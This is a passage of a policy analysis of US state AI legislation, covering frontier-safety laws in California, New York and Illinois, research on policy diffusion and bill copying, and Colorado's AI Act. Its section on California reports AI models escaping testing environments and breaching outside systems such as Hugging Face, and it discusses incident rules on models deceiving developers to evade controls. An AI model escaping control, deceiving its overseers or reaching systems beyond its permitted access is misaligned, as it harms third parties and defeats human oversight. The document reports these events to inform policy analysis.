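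Illinois combined the two laws. It took New York's 72-hour deadline, higher penalty for repeat violations, and registration system, which requires large developers to disclose their owners and share the cost of running the program. It took whistleblower protection from California. New York had left this out, probably because its existing law may already cover these employees. Illinois also copied the requirement in California's SB 53 for an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates for the employee who made the report, though Davis Wright Tremaine lists this as an advance on California's law. Illinois left out the public computing cluster that California planned in SB 53.

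All three laws place some duties on smaller frontier developers too. In Illinois, a company below the revenue threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report critical incidents. But the act's main civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the state has little means of enforcing those duties against smaller ones.

### The Illinois audit

The most important clause Illinois added is the annual audit. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must employ or work with people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety.

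The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. To protect secrets, it can require the auditor to read the unredacted versions on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

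In California and New York, developers only have to describe how they use third parties to assess risk. Latham & Watkins calls this a self-described commitment, since neither law requires an outsider to check the result. The Illinois audit is therefore a stronger check. It tests whether a developer complies with the law's framework section, including whether it follows its own framework, but not whether its limits on dangerous capabilities are strict enough. A developer with a vague framework could pass, while one with demanding rules that missed some of them could get a worse report. If audit results come to matter to investors or customers, companies may have a reason to promise less.

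Finding auditors may also be difficult. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from the developers.

All three states let a developer comply by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as equivalent, but Illinois accepts only standards that require independent audits at least as strict as its own. A federal rule based on disclosure alone might satisfy California and New York, but developers would still need an audit for Illinois.

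The audit and the Illinois framework duty begin two years after California's framework duty did. The public loses little from the delay in the framework duty, because the same companies already publish frameworks for California. But nobody will know how well the audits work until at least 2028, so a state that copies the audit clause in 2027 will have only its design to go on.

### Partial adoption and failed bills

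States do not always adopt the whole template. Connecticut's SB 5 adopted the template's definitions and whistleblower protection, but not its safety frameworks or incident reports. New York adopted the framework but left out the whistleblower section.

Davis Wright Tremaine counts three states and leaves out Connecticut, which fits the template argument. Under Connecticut's SB 5, an employee can report a catastrophic danger, but the developer doesn't have to tell the public how it manages such dangers.

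A Republican legislator sponsored Michigan's frontier-safety bill, HB 4668. Phillips-Robins and Singer mention that Michigan and Utah have transparency bills that overlap with SB 53. Massachusetts also had a frontier bill, S 2630. None of these had become law when Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier-safety law in July 2026, and neither had the Nebraska and Tennessee bills that combined frontier duties with child-safety plans.

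Illinois also had an earlier proposal, HB 3506, which began with findings by the Illinois General Assembly that AI without proper human control could create new threats to public safety. SB 315, the bill that became law, moved quickly. A floor amendment replaced the entire text of an existing bill in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, and both chambers had passed the new version by May 29. Having two enacted laws to work from probably helped, because legislators did not need to settle the definitions again.

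### Enactment rates and party control

Enactment rates are a fairer test than totals because few legislatures have considered a frontier bill. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found new frontier bills in six states in 2026, and only Illinois enacted one (17%). Of the 34 states that had chatbot bills by March, 29% to 41% enacted one, depending on the definition. Frontier bills did worse by this measure, although one more law would have doubled their rate.

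Including 2025 makes the difference smaller. Legislators proposed frontier rules in at least eight states over the two years: California, Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, New York, Tennessee and Utah. Three of the eight (38%) enacted them, and the true rate is lower if other states also had bills. Even this comparison may overstate the template's chances, because California and New York have large technology industries and Democratic majorities, so sponsors could expect more support there than in most states. The figures suggest that a frontier bill has a reasonable chance in a favorable legislature, but they aren't evidence of how one would do in the 40 or so states that have not tried it.

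All three states with full laws have Democratic trifectas, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the template will spread nationally. But support broadened between the first law and the third. California's SB 53 had two Democratic sponsors and passed its final Senate vote 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classes the Illinois bill as broadly bipartisan, and the Illinois Senate approved it 52–5 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, 2026).

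The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says plainly that California and New York supplied the model for the law, and Illinois Republicans did not attack the law for its origins. But Republicans in a Democratic legislature can support a popular bill without spending their own party's time and political capital on it.

Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald. Like Newsom's description of SB 53 as a blueprint, this shows that governors intend the template to spread, but it isn't evidence that the template will.

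The template may be easy to adopt partly because it requires little of the state. An agency needs a way to receive reports and keep them confidential, but it doesn't have to evaluate a model. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither SB 53 nor RAISE specifies how officials should analyze the incident reports and internal risk summaries they receive. Unless officials work that out, the reports may have little effect on how companies behave.

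### California's move beyond disclosure

California began to depart from its own template in September 2026, when Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. According to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, SB 1047, including a "kill switch" for AI models.

The resulting recommendations appeared on November 18. They would have the state set baseline safety standards, which SB 53 leaves to the companies, as Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) explains. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

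These proposals followed dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Bonta said experimental models had escaped OpenAI's control during the summer and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other systems. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

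The template covers such incidents poorly. The Illinois act, whose definition closely follows California's, requires a company to report a critical safety incident in four situations:

- someone gains unauthorized access to model weights, or changes or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed as a result
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed
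- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A model that breaks into another company's network without injuring anyone would usually fall under none of the first three categories. It might fall under the fourth, but only if the model had deceived its developer and the developer judged that the deception increased the risk of catastrophe. The act also excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. States that copied California's definition have the same gap, and the shorter deadline in New York and Illinois does not close it. Newsom's plan calls for broader incident reporting.

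Legislators then introduced bills when the new session opened on December 7. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act goes furthest in regulating how companies do research. It would apply to the five fastest-moving AI labs, which Becker did not name. They would publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to safety and to improving capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would also cap the share of computing power used for self-improvement and make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls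 these restrictions "speed limits".

Accounts differ on when the limits would apply. One report by Focal News describes caps that the Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust every quarter. Another, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes a power to intervene once AI progress threatens security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then limit frontier research, restrict the automation of AI research or require companies to devote a set share of their computing power to reducing risk. The office might never use such a power, whereas standing caps would affect the labs from the start.

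Senator Jerry McNerney introduced two more bills. One would temporarily pause development of self-improvement technology, and the other would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously.

These proposals and the earlier template share advocates. Encode and Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, are also sponsoring Senator Josh Becker's bill, this time with Bonta. Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents the bill as consumer protection, although its main duties concern research inside AI companies. The label suggests that Becker expects consumer protection to win more support than frontier safety. The incidents may also help by giving supporters real cases to cite.

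The bills were only just introduced, and Newsom will have left office before the legislature can send them to a governor. If they pass, other states will have two Californian models to choose from. The monthly reports would be fairly easy to add to an existing disclosure law, but the research limits would be harder because officials would have to judge when AI progress had become dangerous and how much computing power a company could safely devote to research.

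California also has an advantage over most states because the AI industry is concentrated there. A state without a leading lab has little direct power over research that never leaves a company's own computers. It could bar the company from selling models to its residents, but that would be much more drastic than asking for a published framework.

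## Whether similar laws are copied or arise separately

The consumer-protection and template views both assume that states borrow from one another. A third view is that states pass similar laws mainly because they have similar politics and respond to the same events. People in every state read about teenagers who died after conversations with chatbots. The same few companies sell the same products across the country, and legislators from the same party tend to want similar rules for them. Ten legislatures could therefore pass chatbot laws in the same year without looking at one another's.

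Braun and Gilardi (2006) point out that governments can adopt the same policy one after another while each decides independently. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008) supports this by comparing two versions of a mathematical model, one in which governments learn only from their own experience with a policy and one in which they also learn from each other's experiments. The two versions produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

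Many studies of state policy do not test whether governments influence one another. Matthews and Boehmke (2026), in *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, reviewed 79 articles on policy adoption or diffusion from a leading journal of state politics. Thirty had no measure of such influence.

A legislature's decision to regulate AI and its choice of text may have different causes. Legislators might take up chatbots because of a local tragedy, for example, and then copy another state's bill to save time. The third view could therefore be right about why legislatures act but wrong about where they get their wording.

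### How a shared shock can look like diffusion

Researchers often test for diffusion by estimating a state's yearly chance of adopting a law. If p is the chance that a state without the law adopts it this year, a simple model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bX + cS

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of adoption, and the constant a sets the starting level. X is a trait of the state, such as its wealth or governing party. S is the share of the state's peers that already have the law, where peers might be its neighbors or states run by the same party. b and c measure how much the trait and the peers matter. If states ignore each other, c is zero.

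Shipan and Volden used the same approach in their antismoking study. A city's odds of adopting a law were 49% higher for each ten-point rise in their learning measure. If peers affected states as strongly, a state with a 10% chance of adopting a law when none of its peers had it would have a 35% chance once 40% of them did.

The estimate of c goes wrong when the model leaves out something that affects many states at once. Imagine 20 states, ten Democratic and ten Republican, that never look at each other, so the true value of c is zero. Over three years, news coverage of chatbot harms grows. It makes every state more likely to pass a chatbot law, but Democratic states respond more strongly. On average, this would happen:

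| Year | Party | States that already have the law | Chance that each remaining state adopts | New laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Democratic | 0 of 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | Republican | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | Democratic | 1 of 10 | 33% | 3 |
| 2 | Republican | 0 of 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 3 | Democratic | 4 of 10 | 50% | 3 |
| 3 | Republican | 1 of 10 | 22% | 2 |

No state influenced another, but a researcher who treated states of the same party as peers and left out the news coverage would see what looked like strong diffusion. States adopted the law 7% of the time when none of their peers had it, 28% when 10% of their peers did, and 50% when 40% did.

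Comparing states only within the same year does not solve the problem. In year 3, Democratic states have more peers with the law and are also more likely to adopt it, because their party affects both. The researcher could let the effect of the news differ by party. That would remove the bias, but it would leave nothing to compare, since all the Democratic states in a given year have the same peers.

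Researchers who study social networks face the same difficulty. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two nearly universal sources of error. One is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. The other is environmental confounding, which occurs when connected people are exposed to the same outside influences. In the example, party creates the first problem and news coverage creates the second.

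Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that researchers can't separate similarity from influence without strong assumptions. They also show that simple imitation can produce a strong correlation between people's lasting traits and their choices, even when the traits have no natural connection to those choices. So even if only wealthy Democratic states have a law, they may have copied it from each other because they pay attention to similar states, rather than acting separately.

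### Wealth, party and neighbors

The largest differences between states in AI lawmaking do correlate with the states' traits. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, published by the Brookings Institution think tank, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) compared 385 AI bills with each state's age profile, income, poverty, governor's party and voting patterns. They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that occur together with an outcome rather than estimating each condition's separate effect.

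States tended to have many AI bills if they had a Democratic-leaning electorate and a younger population, or high income and a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington had both combinations. States tended to have few bills if they had a Republican-leaning electorate, or an older population with either low income or a Republican governor. Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money and staff to regulate AI, while others have the means but oppose regulation.

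All three states with full frontier-safety laws are among the six that had both favorable combinations, so the third view can explain, without any diffusion, which states acted on frontier safety. But Denford and colleagues did not measure whether states influenced each other, so their results would look much the same if the six states had copied one another.

The study mainly explains how many bills legislators introduce, so it is also a weak guide to which states enact laws. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports that Texas, Maryland and Georgia enacted the most AI laws from 2020 to 2025, with 43 between them. California introduced far more bills than most states but was not in the top ten for enactments.

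Chatbot laws fit the Brookings pattern poorly. Denford and colleagues count them among transparency bills, which they say conservative states treat as a low priority. Yet Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska enacted chatbot laws within months of their January 2026 article. A vivid enough event may lead states to act even when their politics would otherwise prevent it. This is still compatible with the third view, but it suggests that shared events matter more than shared politics.

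In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) tested state traits and peer influence together. They began with 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27, and estimated each state's yearly chance of adopting an AI law. Their models measured peer influence in two ways: whether a bordering state had already adopted an AI law, and whether an ideologically similar state had. Neither measure was a significant predictor of adopting AI laws or introducing AI bills.

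States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators worried about appearing to welcome a technology that might destroy jobs. There was weaker evidence that large economies and full Democratic control made adoption more likely. The chance of adoption also rose from year to year, which is consistent with growing national attention to AI.

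These results are weak evidence against diffusion. The models had 15 explanatory variables and at most 27 enactments, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of neighbors. All AI laws also counted as one policy, although a state that sets up a study committee has little to copy from a neighbor that regulates insurers. The economic results are also hard to interpret. Inflation was a single national figure for each year, so its apparent effect could reflect anything else that changed nationally. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short.

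Other studies disagree about neighbors. *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026) models influence between pairs of states and finds that economic capacity and professional legislatures drive AI policy, while geographic proximity does not. The UC Davis researchers, who classified 1,116 AI bills and 175 laws, found in preliminary results that enactment by neighboring states significantly predicted a state's own behavior, which they call a "keeping up with the Jones effect". Their data run to 2025, three years later than those of Parinandi and colleagues, and cover many more laws. But neighbors often have similar economies and politics, so the correlation could still come from both responding to the same event.

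Research on other policies suggests that states are now more likely to be influenced by states under the same party's control than by nearby states. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) studied 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had adopted it, but after 2000 it was whether states under the same party's control had.

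They then tried to rule out the explanation that voters in these states wanted the same things. Adding survey data on voters' views and data on migration between states cut the apparent effect of geography by nearly half, but hardly changed the effect of party control. In the most recent two decades, states that moved from divided government to control by one party also became more likely to pass that party's laws, but not bipartisan ones.

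DellaVigna and Kim warn that these patterns are not causal. Legislators from the same party may pass similar laws for at least two reasons. They may share beliefs and reach the same answer separately, or the party's allies may give them the same bill. In line with the second explanation, *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) attributes much of the partisan pattern to coordination among activists, interest groups and policymakers. Comparing the wording of the bills might help distinguish the two explanations, which adoption dates can't do.

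### How home-state politics shapes a bill

Some of the best examples of the third view come from the earliest AI laws. Parinandi and colleagues describe three states that responded to algorithmic bias in quite different ways, without a common template. Idaho restricted it in bail and sentencing, Colorado in insurance, and Illinois in hiring and credit.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied debates over AI laws in the same three states between 2019 and 2022. They found that sponsors attached AI to whichever existing policy area was politically easiest, which the researchers call subsystem shopping. They also surveyed legislators in 44 states and found broad bipartisan support for AI regulation. But only 129 of the 7,355 legislators they contacted responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Bipartisan support later narrowed as lobbying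 became more coordinated and bills moved from studying AI to regulating it.

Home-state politics also decides which bills survive. In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues analyzed 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026. They found that referral to a specialist committee was the main obstacle to a floor vote, while bipartisan support mattered most for enactment. Copied bills go through the same committees as original ones, so a state can reject a template for reasons unrelated to its content. A low enactment rate therefore doesn't show that legislators weren't copying.

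### Measuring shared wording

Researchers use text reuse, the measurable overlap in wording between bills, as evidence of copying, because two legislatures that reach the same idea separately are unlikely to write the same long passage.

Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, applied this idea to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. They used an algorithm that biologists developed to match genetic sequences. It finds the highest-scoring run of matching words in two bills, adding points for each match and subtracting them for gaps and substitutions. Two bills can therefore score highly even if one says "facility" where the other says "renewable energy property".

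Standard legal phrases are a problem for any such method, because unrelated bills often begin with the same enacting clause. Linder and colleagues lowered a passage's score if its words were common in a random sample of other matches. They then checked the scores against earlier research on diffusion. Pairs of states that this research had linked had text-reuse scores about 46% higher than those of other pairs.

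High scores were reliable signs that two bills covered similar policies, but the method missed most of the similar pairs. A high score is therefore much better evidence of copying than a low score is of independent drafting. Across state legislation generally, only about 43,000 of 225 million comparisons (0.02%) scored above 1,000, and the average score was about 22, so a low rate of copying among AI bills would not be unusual.

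Eunji Emily Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, compared the full texts of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Kim found four patterns:

- legislators reintroduced their own state's bills in later sessions
- legislators filed duplicate bills within one session
- bills in different states used similar language
- legislators reused text from another state's earlier session, though only to a limited extent

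The first two patterns mean that raw counts of similar bills can overstate how much states influence each other. A New York senator who refiles a failed bill every session creates several near-identical texts without influence from another state. Kim concludes that similarity often reflects these routines and the wish to signal a position more than direct diffusion.

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference summary that appears to describe the same research, adds that copying across states was rare and mostly involved definitions. Definitions are natural to borrow because drafters need a workable description of "artificial intelligence" whatever they want to do about it, and companies prefer one definition across the country. Two laws that share a definition can still impose different duties.

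Kim also found that bills were more likely to pass when they had more co-sponsors and when their sponsors belonged to the same political side as both the legislature and the governor. States with larger economies were less likely to pass a given bill, although Parinandi and colleagues had found weak evidence that such states were more likely to adopt AI laws. Both results can be true if these states introduce many bills and pass a small share of them.

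### The Workday, Lawyers' Committee and ALEC model bills

The most direct test of copying in AI legislation starts with known templates. A model bill is a draft law that an organization writes for many legislatures to use. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a joint report from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, searched for text from three of them:

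- **Workday's model bill.** Workday sells human resources software. It reportedly wrote and promoted the draft, which Recorded Future News obtained and made public in March 2024.
- **The Online Civil Rights Act.** The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil rights group, released it in December 2023.
- **The Model State Artificial Intelligence Act.** The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organization known for its model bills, completed it in August 2024.

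The search had five steps:

1. Pham and colleagues collected bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 that contained terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "facial recognition". They removed budget bills and bills that mentioned the subject only in passing. This left 1,804 bills, of which 240 were federal.
2. They shortened the 245 bills that were longer than 5,000 words, keeping the opening and the passages around the search terms.
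3. They split every bill and model bill into sentences and ignored sentences of fewer than ten words.
4. They gave each pair of sentences a fuzzy-match score from 0% to 100%, based on how many insertions and deletions it would take to turn one into the other. Replacing "consumer" with "individual" in a long sentence barely lowers the score, but rewriting the sentence can lower it a lot.
5. They flagged a bill as highly similar if at least ten sentences of a model bill scored 80% or more against its text.

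The method worked well on a known case. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which the Lawyers' Committee endorsed, matched the committee's model almost sentence by sentence and in the same order. The comparison also showed that the bill's sponsors had left out the model's section on data security.

Across the whole collection, however, few bills met the threshold:

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where legislators introduced the matching bills |
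|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), Massachusetts (2), New York (2), Washington (1) |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington (1 each) |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah (1 each) |

At most 25 bills matched, or 1.4% of the collection, and fewer if any bill matched more than one model. Only 20 of the matches were in state legislatures. These figures give little support to the idea that a few organizations write most of the country's AI bills.

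The percentage depends on which bills are counted. About 30% of the 1,804 bills concerned task forces, and many others dealt with deepfakes or schools, so they would not be expected to copy a civil rights bill or a human resources company's draft. Pham and colleagues placed 319 bills in a group on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems. If all 21 matches with the Workday and Lawyers' Committee models came from that group, they would make up nearly 7% of it, a small minority but a noticeable share for two documents.

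The matches also divide by party. All four ALEC matches came from states with Republican legislatures. Every state match with the other two models came from a state with a Democratic legislature, except one Workday match in Oklahoma. This fits DellaVigna and Kim's finding that policies now move mainly between states run by the same party. In this case, the shared text makes it less likely that the states reached the same answer separately.

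A close match doesn't show who copied whom. Three bills from 2023 resembled Workday's model, which became public only in 2024. Pham and colleagues can't tell whether Workday had already shared its draft with legislators or had borrowed from their bills. The direction of copying is also unclear for the four 2023 matches with the Lawyers' Committee model, which the committee released only that December. The study also used the latest version of each bill, so amendments after 2023 could have added some of the matching text.

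### Copying that the search could miss

The study's data end five months before Newsom signed SB 53 and before the first companion-chatbot laws spread, so they include none of the 2026 laws that Brennen counted. The study therefore can't show whether legislators copied the laws that now matter most to the template view.

It also searched for text from three organizations, not from other states. An Illinois bill copied entirely from a California bill would count as original unless the text also resembled a model bill from one of the three organizations. For AI safety, other states' laws are probably more important templates than model bills. Companies can also influence the text through amendments and negotiations, without writing a model bill.

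A ten-sentence threshold can miss short passages that a bill copies exactly, which may include the definitions that legislators borrow most often. Shortening the 245 long bills, to an average of 23% of their text, could also have removed copied sections that did not contain a search term.

Paraphrasing can also hide copying. In 2024, reporters at The Record, Recorded Future's news site, read state bills and identified six with similarities to Workday's draft. Pham and colleagues used a program to compare sentences, and one of the six, Connecticut's SB 2, fell below the threshold they set. But their search did find an Oklahoma bill that the reporters had not listed.

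Comparing the meanings of state laws could detect copying even if a drafter rewrote every sentence of a borrowed bill. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* used a language model to find sentences with nearly the same meaning even when the words differed, and also counted identical phrases of five, eight and ten words. In one of its examples, West Virginia and Utah both copied from a template by TeachAI, an education initiative.

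But similar meaning is weaker evidence of copying than identical wording, because two legislatures that separately decide to require chatbot warnings will write sentences with much the same meaning. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) compares meaning for a different purpose, to score how closely documents match descriptions of particular policy goals. Those scores can show that two bills share a goal, but not that one came from the other. Comparing both wording and meaning would help show whether similar bills share text or only aims.

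### Whether frontier law is an exception

Kim and Pham and colleagues found little copying across hundreds of AI bills, yet the three frontier-safety laws share long passages. This may be partly because there are so few of them. When only one or two states have written a law on a technical subject, a drafter has an obvious text to start from, whereas a drafter working on deepfakes or automated hiring has dozens of bills to choose from.

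State politics explains fairly well which states passed frontier laws, but not how those laws are worded. A wealthy Democratic state might decide on its own to regulate the most advanced models, but it is very unlikely to choose California's exact figures for computing power, revenue, casualties and damage without copying them. New York's legislators chose a different threshold in their first version, before the state adopted California's wording.

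Arbitrary numbers are also useful evidence of copying in chatbot law. The repeated use of a three-hour interval for reminding users that a chatbot is not human suggests that many of the states that acted in 2026 borrowed the rule. News of teenagers' deaths can explain why so many legislatures acted that year, and a legislator working independently could easily decide to require a reminder, but nothing about the deaths points to an interval of three hours.

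Some similarities between the frontier laws could have arisen without one legislature copying another. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. Several leading companies had published safety frameworks before any state required them. Three legislatures could each have turned that practice into a legal duty, with the companies as their common source. This could explain the duty to publish a framework, but not the shared thresholds and exceptions.

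Frontier law may therefore be an extreme case of the pattern Kim found, since its definitions have spread furthest. Connecticut copied them without the main duties. New York and Illinois also took most of the duties, which is unusual among AI bills. With only three full laws, though, no statistical model could separate the effect of California's example from the effects of party, wealth and a shared set of advocates. The wider group of comparable laws is also small. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counts only 33 enacted AI laws, from 12 states, with specific rules for companies that develop or deploy AI.

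A better test would start with a newer collection of bills. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, identified 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills and classified each by purpose. Of the AI bills, 61.7% were regulatory, and about a quarter only set up studies, task forces or reports. Removing those procedural bills would keep them from lowering the apparent rate of copying.

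Researchers could then search the regulatory bills for text from SB 53, RAISE and the first two chatbot laws, treating each of these laws as a model bill. They would need every dated version of each bill, because much of the borrowing happens in amendments. They would also need a baseline, such as how closely SB 53 resembles bills on the same subject written before its text existed. If later bills matched it much more closely than earlier ones did, ordinary legal language and shared subject matter could not explain the difference. The search should include failed bills, because a legislature can reject a bill that its sponsor copied word for word.

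Even this would not show why drafters borrowed the text. The simplest way to find out is to ask them. Matthews and Boehmke describe earlier studies in which researchers asked state officials which other states they relied on for information. Only about eight states have had frontier bills, so a researcher could interview the sponsors and drafters of nearly all the bills. Their answers could also reveal a common source outside government, such as an advocacy group that sent the same draft to several states.

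The next frontier laws will provide more evidence. Maryland, New Jersey and Washington have the same political and economic conditions as the three states that have already acted. The third view would look much stronger if they passed frontier laws with their own definitions and thresholds. If a poorer or Republican-run state enacted California's thresholds and duties almost unchanged, similar politics could not explain the resemblance.

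## Whether competition between states weakens or aligns AI rules

States borrow AI rules from one another, but they also compete for companies, jobs and investment. One prediction, often called a race to the bottom, is that competition weakens AI rules because states that fear losing business repeal them or never pass them. The opposite prediction is the California effect, in which a large state's strict rule becomes the national standard because companies follow it everywhere.

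Mallinson and colleagues describe pressure both to align state rules and to weaken them. Differences between states raise a company's costs, since it must learn each state's rules and take extra steps to comply. They also give companies leverage over states that want their business.

AI companies' leverage over a state depends on whether its rules apply to businesses based there or to anyone who serves its residents. A company can avoid the first kind of rule by moving away, but it can avoid the second only by giving up those customers. Frontier laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). This may help explain why California enacted the first frontier-safety law even though it has the most AI companies to lose.

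### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado is the main test of the race to the bottom because it enacted the broadest state AI law, then replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It required developers, and the businesses that used their systems (deployers), to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it followed a list of steps, including a risk-management program, an impact assessment, an annual review and a report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

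Governor Jared Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024, but wrote to legislators that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition (The Colorado Sun, 2024). The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, argued that letting people appeal any unfavorable decision would discourage developers from doing business in the state. In a letter published on June 13, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the act, promised to revise it (State of Colorado, 2024).

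The revision took almost two years. A 2025 bill failed, and Polis put the act on the agenda of a special session that August. Legislators nearly reached a deal, but it collapsed over a proposal to make developers and deployers jointly liable, which would have let an injured person collect the full amount from either one. They instead moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that almost all the votes against the delay came from Democrats, some of whom accused their colleagues of giving in to technology companies. In *Colorado's AI Act*, Simon took the episode as proof of the law's resilience because every core duty had survived.

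In October 2025, Polis convened a new work group with members from consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capital firms. The group released a draft replacement with unanimous support on March 17, 2026, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a report based on a tracker of state AI bills.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the original act on April 9. It made six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). The Justice Department (2026) then moved to join the case on xAI's side, arguing that the act forced companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. On April 27, a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement at the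 joint request of xAI, the department and Weiser.

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced the replacement, SB 189, on May 1. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, compared with 28–7 and 41–22 for the original act. Polis signed it on May 14. The table draws on the legislature's summary of the 2024 act and the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

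| Subject | 2024 AI Act | SB 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No such duty, though other civil rights law still applies |
| Deployer's internal work | Risk-management program, impact assessment and annual review | Records kept for three years |
| Developer's documents | Information for impact assessments, and a public statement on managing risk | Intended uses, types of training data, known limits and instructions for human review |
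| Notice to the person affected | When a system makes a decision or is a substantial factor in it | At the point of interaction, with an explanation within 30 days of an unfavorable decision |
| Challenging a decision | Correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Correction of data, and a right to request human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with 60 days to fix a violation, where possible, in cases brought before 2030 |

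The law firm DLA Piper titled its analysis *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), while PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results. The rights of individuals mostly survived, but the state no longer requires companies to look for bias. Individual appeals are a poor substitute because a rejected job applicant can ask a human to reconsider but can't see how the system treated thousands of other applicants.

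SB 189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but penalties may come later because the order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also covers replacement legislation. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts final rules to request an injunction, and the pause in enforcement covers alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

### Competitiveness, compliance cost and legal pressure

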